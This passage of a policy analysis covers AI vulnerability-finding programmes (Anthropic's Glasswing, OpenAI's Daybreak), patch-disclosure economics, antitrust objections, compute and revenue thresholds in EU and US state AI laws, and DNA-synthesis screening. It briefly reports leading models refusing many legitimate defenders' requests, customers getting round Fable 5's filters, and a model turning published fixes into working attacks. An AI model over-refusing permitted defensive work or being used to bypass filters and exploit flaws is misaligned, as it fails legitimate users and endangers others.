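The fit is poor once a flaw has been found, because each of the 680 projects has its own maintainers, and a fast repair in one project doesn't fix the other 679. Companies that own their code can repair flaws much faster. Customers of Anthropic's scanning tool, Claude Security, used a less capable Claude model to repair over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to open source's reliance on volunteers.

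Users must then install the repair, and publishing it can increase the danger for those who don't, because attackers can study what changed. GLM-5.3 has already turned Firefox fixes into working attacks this way. Suppose 1,000 computers have a flaw that attackers have a 5% chance of discovering. On average, 50 computers are exposed to an attack. If the maintainers publish a repair and 90% of users install it, only 100 computers still have the flaw, but the chance that attackers know about it might rise to 60%. An average of 60 computers would then be exposed, 10 more than before. With these numbers, publishing the repair lowers the average only if at least about 92% of users install it.

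Leaving the flaw alone is still a bad plan if better models will soon be widely available. If those models raised the chance of discovery to 50% and nobody repaired the flaw, the average would be 500 computers. Finding flaws early is therefore valuable, but much of that value depends on how quickly other people act.

Access to the model is a club good. A wolfSSL repair is available to everyone, but a bank outside the club can't use Mythos Preview to scan its in-house software.

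### Why a company would pay

Anthropic runs much of its own infrastructure on the open-source projects it scans, so some of the repairs protect Anthropic directly. It may be like the large developer in Olson's privileged group, but it has published nothing showing whether this benefit covers the cost.

Anthropic also gains customers, because the free credits introduced some of the world's largest companies to a model they would later pay to use. The publicity probably helped to sell Claude Security too. Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move". He also disputes that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic cites good results from the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers, but these results came from particular tests and don't establish how the models compare on real software.

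Anthropic learned from working with partners what its model could do in real systems before it offered anything similar to the public. It wanted to sell such models widely once its filters were strong enough, and it launched Fable 5 two months after Glasswing began. Customers who got round the filters could not exploit flaws that had been repaired by then. The repairs should also reduce the risk of lawsuits, though this was probably a minor motive because liability is so uncertain.

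Glasswing is therefore partly a public service and partly preparation for Anthropic's own product. The second motive helps explain the spending, so a developer with no such product to launch might spend much less.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's Daybreak programme also gives approved defenders access to models with fewer cyber restrictions. According to Tarre's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with specialist cyber model* (2026), OpenAI introduced two levels in August. Daybreak Blue offers general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol with filters adjusted for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models for finding flaws and testing systems, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber. Defenders had good reason to want the less restricted models, since Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that leading models were refusing many of their requests.

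OpenAI announced the two levels shortly after slowing its work on GPT-6 Astra because of the model's cyber abilities, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. After Astra's release in September, OpenAI planned to use Daybreak to widen access to the advanced cyber work it had restricted. Anthropic had made a similar split in June, when it released Fable 5 to the public and kept Mythos 5 for Glasswing members.

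OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months, ten times the value of Anthropic's credits. But each company values its contribution at prices it sets itself, so the two figures are a poor measure of which company is giving up more.

#### Duplication or division

The two programmes share some members. Tech Edition's *OpenAI launches Daybreak cybersecurity initiative to rival Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* lists six companies among Daybreak's early partners. Four of them, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare, also worked with Anthropic. This overlap may be useful, because a second model could find flaws that the first missed.

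If a program has 100 flaws and two models each independently find 40 of them, together they find 64 different flaws, since 16 turn up twice. The second search gives a large company with plenty of engineers 24 more flaws to fix. A volunteer who has time to repair only 30 gains nothing for now and has to sort through 80 reports instead of 40.

OpenAI can't easily avoid searching for flaws that Anthropic has already found, because Anthropic publishes only a coded fingerprint of each finding until the deadline for private repair has passed. Anthropic can use the fingerprint later to prove what it knew, but OpenAI can't use it to identify the flaw. Duplicate discoveries already happen. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic reported them. A trusted organisation could compare both companies' lists in confidence, though neither company seems to have arranged this.

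Patch the Planet, a part of Daybreak that began in June, comes closer to dividing the work. OpenAI pays security engineers to check findings before maintainers see them and to help write the repairs. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week its engineers found hundreds of bugs in 19 projects, filed 51 reports and submitted 64 proposed changes to the code. The maintainers still had to accept those changes, so the 64 can't be compared with Anthropic's count of repairs. But the programme adds labour where the backlog is largest. A second source of repair work would be much more useful than a second source of reports, and Anthropic said in June that it also intended to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them.

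### The competition objection

In April, Madhavi Singh argued in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition policy, that Glasswing might break Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Her main concerns were that powerful companies were exchanging technical information in private, which could lead them to align their behaviour in the market, and that they could start securing their products before their competitors. She gave the examples of Google's browser and of CrowdStrike, which was a member while smaller security firms were not. She also noted that nobody had explained how Anthropic chose the members.

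The browser example is weak because Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft all make browsers that compete with Google's, and all three had access to Mythos Preview. The concern about small security firms is harder to dismiss, because their customers may well prefer a supplier that has the best model.

The legal answer depends partly on who decided to exclude them. Section 1 applies to agreements, and a company that chooses its own customers usually faces less legal risk than a group that agrees to exclude someone. Anthropic appears to have chosen the members itself. But AI Central points out that Amazon, a member, also owns a stake in Anthropic, so at least one member profits if Glasswing makes Anthropic more valuable. Microsoft, another member, owns about 27% of OpenAI, which makes it harder to see the members as one commercial bloc.

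American regulators have said that a properly designed arrangement for sharing information on cyber threats "is not likely to raise antitrust concerns" (quoted in Braverman, 2014, *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*). That view applies much better to sharing news of a flaw than to exclusive use of a model. ICLE, which proposed the safe zone for research partnerships, wants a similar one for sharing information on cyber threats, so that companies don't abandon useful projects out of caution. Neither the regulators nor ICLE was writing about Glasswing.

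Singh wants Anthropic to request a business review from the Justice Department, not to end the project. The review could limit what members share, how long their exclusive access lasts and what they use the model for. The department handled such requests quickly for medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. Requesting a review would have been a modest burden in April. A review matters less now that other firms can apply for similar models from two competing developers, provided both approve small firms on fair terms.

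### Who is left out

Anthropic said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the best cyber tools. Glasswing had about 200 members, which is one for every thousand that need access if the total is 200,000. It made sense to begin with widely used software, because one repair there protects many users, but those repairs don't fix a small firm's own code. OpenAI's $1 billion is aimed partly at this gap, with places for community banks, local governments and non-profits.

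Organisations outside the United States also depend on American policy. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to switch off both models for everyone to comply. A foreign hospital or power company can therefore lose its best defensive tool overnight because of a decision it has no say in.

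Maintainers can apply for access but may not have time to use it. Some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. If the $4 million in donations were split evenly among the 680 projects that had received reports by November, each would get about $5,900, which would pay for very little skilled work. HackerOne's *Patch the Planet* says that OpenAI's funding keeps the cost of checking and fixing flaws from falling on maintainers. This arrangement is better for them than free access to a model that produces more reports.

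### If the most capable developer stops

Glasswing is evidence for leaving much of the search for flaws to one or two capable developers. It is little evidence for leaving them the whole job of finding and fixing flaws, because they can't release repairs to other people's software or install them on other people's computers. Those who benefit without searching could still pay for some of the searching.

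The June order showed, on a small scale, what happens when the leading developer stops providing access. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) notes that only Glasswing members had Mythos 5, so they lost the newest version within days of its launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said its other models would keep working, which presumably let members return to Mythos Preview. Fable 5 was back in use by August.

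A longer stop would not undo any repairs, but it could keep findings from reaching the people who can fix the software. In November, almost 33,000 of the candidate flaws Anthropic had found had not reached a maintainer. Many may be minor or mistaken, but attackers could use later models to rediscover the real ones. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. The earlier end of that range was December 2026.

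Having a second developer makes it less likely that the work will stop altogether. If each has a 10% chance of stopping in a given year, independently of the other, the chance that both stop is 1%. However, one government order could stop both, and if only Anthropic stopped, OpenAI would have to search again for flaws that only Anthropic knows about. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to do this work. Such a body could hold a protected copy of the unreported findings, so that other engineers could continue from Anthropic's list if the company stopped.

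## Laws that place the duties on the largest developers

Anthropic and OpenAI can stop paying for other people's security whenever they choose. A legal duty is harder to drop, but legislators first have to decide which developers it binds. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all put the heaviest duties on a small group of developers and light duties or none on the rest. These jurisdictions measure size differently, and some developers of dangerous models fall outside the group.

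### Where each law draws the line

The laws use "operations" to mean the additions and multiplications done in training a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, whatever the developer's revenue. A developer whose model exceeds this threshold can argue that it doesn't pose such risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities.

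California, New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds, one for training compute and one for revenue. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any "frontier developer", meaning one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. The developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

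According to JD Supra, New York's original RAISE Act instead covered models that had used more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing. It also covered models distilled from them using over $5 million of computing. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment brought in California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no clause on distilled models.

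Illinois followed with its own AI safety law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) reports that the House had passed the bill 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. The text is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Law | Who has the full duties | Full duties | Duties that remain below the line | Maximum penalties |
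|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models over 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission; no revenue test | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Technical documentation (with an exception for open models), copyright policy, summary of training data | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of risk assessments, report on internal use every three months | Over 10²⁶ operations only: basic report on each model, incident reports within 15 days, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
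| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | As California | As California, plus a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the regulator's costs | As California, but incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, for large developers only |
| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | As California | As New York, but with a yearly disclosure statement; framework and annual independent audit from 2028 | As New York | As New York |

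A developer that has never trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations has no duties under the three state laws. A developer that has trained such a model but has revenue of $500 million or less must publish which languages the model supports and what it is meant for, but not whether it tested whether the model could help with biological weapons. None of the three laws sets a civil penalty for a developer of this size that fails to file this basic report.

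### What the duties amount to

The state laws require a large developer to write and follow its own framework, which explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and how it reduces the risk. They don't prescribe any particular test, so a company that promises little can comply with little effort, although a thin framework would look bad next to its rivals'. The EU goes further, because the AI Act itself requires developers to evaluate their models and reduce the risks.

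All three states define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. They exclude information that people can easily get from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't disregard a danger just because a rival's model already provides the same information. Some competitor clauses would allow a developer to do that.

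From 2028, Illinois will also require each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year and give it all the unredacted material it reasonably needs. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any significant departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audit covers compliance with the rules on frameworks and reports, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass while its model remained dangerous.

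The developer may not make the auditor's pay depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. A firm like Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic, might not qualify to audit it, depending on how Illinois interprets "financial interest". The developer still picks its own auditor, so it could look for a lenient one.

The state penalties are small for the companies they target. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU's rule would allow a fine of up to $600 million for the same developer. The state caps apply to each violation, so fines can add up, but bad publicity is probably the larger threat.

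### California's auditor laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets up a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations", with requirements on their expertise, methods and independence, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

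Neither AB 1405 nor SB 53 appears to require developers to hire an auditor. In a 2025 analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described AB 1405's "covered audits" as those required by some other state statute, and SB 53 doesn't require any. Unless the final version of AB 1405 changed this, California is preparing auditors for audits that so far only Illinois requires. Illinois developers could still use California's registry to find a suitable firm, which would make the registry a small public good shared across states.

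### Four invented developers

Four invented developers show how much depends on the choice of measure. All four have a model that could help with a serious cyberattack.

- Alder is a large closed laboratory with revenue of $20 billion.
- Birch is a small company with revenue of $40 million. Better data and newer methods have made its model nearly as capable as Alder's.
- Cedar is a software company with revenue of $3 billion. It took another company's open-weight model and retrained it to find software flaws.
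- Elm is a foreign company with revenue of $200 million that publishes its models' weights.

As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for every active parameter and every token of training data. Alder trained a model with 500 billion active parameters on 70 trillion tokens, which took

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (7 × 10¹³) = 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

Birch trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which took 1.2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Elm's training took 1.5 × 10²⁶. Cedar started from a model that had taken 3 × 10²⁵ to train, and added only 10²³ of its own.

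| | Revenue over $500 million | Own training over 10²⁶ | Own training over 10²⁵ | Dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Birch | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cedar | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Elm | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The state laws require both high revenue and 10²⁶ operations, so only Alder has the full duties there.

Birch has no duties under the state laws, and it could add seven times the training it has already done before any applied. If it sells its model in Europe, it has the full set of duties there, and it has no earlier model of its own to use as a safe reference model.

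Elm falls in the states' lower tier. The laws define deployment as making a model available for use, modification or copying, which includes publishing its weights. Elm must therefore publish a basic report and notify the states of critical incidents. But it can't see what people do with private copies, so it may never learn of an incident to report. The EU would apply its full duties to Elm, although fining a company with no European office could be difficult.

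Cedar probably isn't covered by any of these laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models aren't frontier developers under the RAISE Act. Retraining a model goes further than that, but the California and New York definitions refer to the computing power that the developer itself "has used". The Illinois definition leaves those words out, so it would be less clear that Cedar is exempt there if the original model's training had used more than 10²⁶ operations.

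Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model counts as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For Cedar, the threshold would be 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times what it used. Laufer and colleagues, whose modelling showed that weak rules for specialists alone can backfire, also warn that regulating only the makers of general-purpose models may give specialists a "free pass".

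#### Why the measures disagree

Revenue shows whether a developer can afford the duties but reveals little about its model. A start-up could raise $5 billion from investors, spend it on training and still have no revenue. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a developer with revenue of $400 million in 2027 and $5 billion in 2028 would not count as large until 2029.

The amount of computation used to train a model is more closely related to the danger it poses, and a developer knows roughly how much it will need before training starts. But the same amount produces a more capable model with better data and methods, and a much less capable one if the developer wastes it. The thresholds also exclude computation used after training, when a model can become more capable by working on a problem for longer.

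Capability matters most for safety, but nobody knows a model's capabilities until somebody has tested it. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the thresholds every year and to favour definitions that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Computation is easier than capability both to estimate before training and to verify from outside. A legislature could combine the two by using computation to decide who must run a short capability test, and the result to decide who has the expensive duties. The Commission can designate models below 10²⁵ operations, which partly achieves this, but only if it notices them.

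### The case for exempting smaller developers

Compliance costs a small company a larger share of its revenue because much of the work is the same at any size. If a framework, reports and an audit cost $4 million a year, that is 0.02% of Alder's revenue but 10% of Birch's. Large developers also use the same work to comply with several laws. Skadden suggests that developers check how their Illinois compliance programmes can fit into any they already have for California and New York.

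This argument is much weaker for a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Reaching 10²⁶ would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. A developer that can afford that can probably afford a $2 million audit, even if it has no revenue yet. At the European threshold, training would cost about $14 million, and the same audit would be a serious burden.

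Legislators also exempt smaller developers because they expect the worst dangers to appear first in the most capable models. In its findings, the California legislature says it wants to track those models "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". This priority makes sense when a danger is new, but less so once other developers reach the same capabilities.

Regulators and auditors also have limited time. If an audit takes a team 40 working days, one team can do six a year, which may be enough for the large developers. Auditing 30 more developers would take five more teams, and auditors are already in short supply. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee delayed the audits in an earlier version of SB 53 until 2030 so that the profession could grow, and the final law left them out. Even a registry of auditors is expensive. The California Senate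 Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports a state agency's estimate that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

### The case against

A fixed compute threshold covers fewer dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two, and would fall below even the European threshold soon after. Legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same abilities, and each reduction would bring in more developers.

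California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed". But the Department of Technology can only recommend new thresholds, which the legislature must pass. If that takes a year from the recommendation, the new thresholds will come too late for open-weight models that trail the best closed ones by three to seven months.

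A large company might also try to stay below the revenue threshold by moving its AI work into a separate firm. The laws largely prevent this by combining the revenue of all companies under common control. They don't count the revenue of investors without control, so a start-up can have very rich backers and still count as small. That may be deliberate, since most start-ups have investors, but it makes revenue a weaker measure of what a developer can afford.

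Exempting Birch is riskier for misuse than for accidents, because misusers whom Alder blocks can move to Birch's model.

An exemption also needn't cover every duty. Reporting an incident takes a few hours and gives regulators information they can't get from anyone else, so it makes sense to require it of Birch and Cedar too. The case for exempting small companies is much stronger for annual audits than for incident reports or a short test for the most dangerous capabilities.

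### Do large developers support these laws to burden rivals?

Large developers have backed some of these laws, which makes critics suspicious. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. AI Central reports that OpenAI dropped its opposition to four California bills in September 2026. It argues that audits and embedded evaluators need legal and compliance teams that only large companies can easily afford. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that calls to slow development came at a "very suspicious" time, when cheaper Chinese open-weight models were undercutting American companies. She also thinks the companies' safety concerns are genuine.

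The exemptions in the state laws are evidence against the charge that large developers support these laws to hurt small competitors. A company with that aim would want a low threshold and no revenue test. OpenAI and Anthropic supported an audit that they will have to pay for and Birch won't. Elm, the kind of open-weight rival they supposedly fear most, has a few light duties and faces no fine.

AI Central also says that open-weight developers have no central organisation where an evaluator could work. This may be true of some volunteer projects, but Moonshot and Z.ai are companies with staff and offices, and an evaluator could work at either one before it publishes a model's weights.

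The accusation is more plausible for medium-sized rivals. A developer with just over $500 million in revenue would spend 0.8% of it on the same $4 million of compliance work, 40 times Alder's share. New York and Illinois also bill large developers "pro rata" for the regulator's costs, but their statutes don't specify how to calculate the shares. Equal shares would take the largest percentage of revenue from the smallest of these developers, as equal fees would in a standards body.

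It is also more plausible in the EU, where Birch has the full duties despite its small revenue, though the Code simplifies some procedures for small companies.

Supporting the state laws also required fairly little of both companies, because they already published safety frameworks. They gain if the laws make large rivals do the same. A company can support a law out of self-interest and still be right about it. A law's effect is better judged by who bears the burden and who is exempt than by who supported it.

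### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Competing companies that make synthetic DNA have shared a safety burden for longer than AI developers have. Customers send in genetic sequences, and the companies manufacture the DNA. Since 2009, members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium have voluntarily checked their customers and the sequences ordered, to avoid supplying material from dangerous pathogens to people who shouldn't have it.

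The consortium estimates that its own members have about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis manufacturing capacity. Their share of dangerous orders could be higher or lower. If it were also 80%, and half of the refused customers found another supplier, the earlier displacement formula suggests that screening would block only 40% of dangerous orders.

Members pay for screening software and for biologists who look into suspicious orders, and they lose the sales they refuse. Honest customers get the same DNA whether or not the seller screens, so few have a reason to pay more for screening. Non-members can therefore easily charge less.

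The disadvantage is greatest for small companies. Suppose a large company spends $1 million a year on screening and fills 500,000 orders, while a small one spends $200,000 and fills 5,000. Screening then costs the large company $2 per order and the small one $40. If an order sells for $200, a small competitor that doesn't screen can charge 20% less and earn the same profit. If cheaper technology brings the price down to $100 and screening costs stay the same, the competitor can charge 40% less.

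Governments have been moving slowly towards compulsory rules. The first American guidance, issued in 2010, was voluntary. Under a 2024 federal framework, researchers with federal funding were to buy only from companies that screen, which put pressure on sellers. President Trump ordered a revision of the framework in May 2025. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal duty in the EU.

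A rule for buyers rewards companies that screen with more sales. A government could similarly buy AI services only from developers that publish their risk assessments. That would give Birch a reason to publish one, but it wouldn't affect people who download Elm's model for free.

Exempting small sellers would make little sense for DNA, because a small company can make the same dangerous sequence as a large one. Frontier AI was different while only a few rich companies could afford the training, but the Birch example shows why that may not last. Some non-profits already offer DNA companies free screening software, which makes it easier to require small sellers to screen without driving them out of business. A state that wanted Birch to test its model could likewise supply the test and the computing power. SB 53 already calls for a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, though only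 if the legislature funds it.
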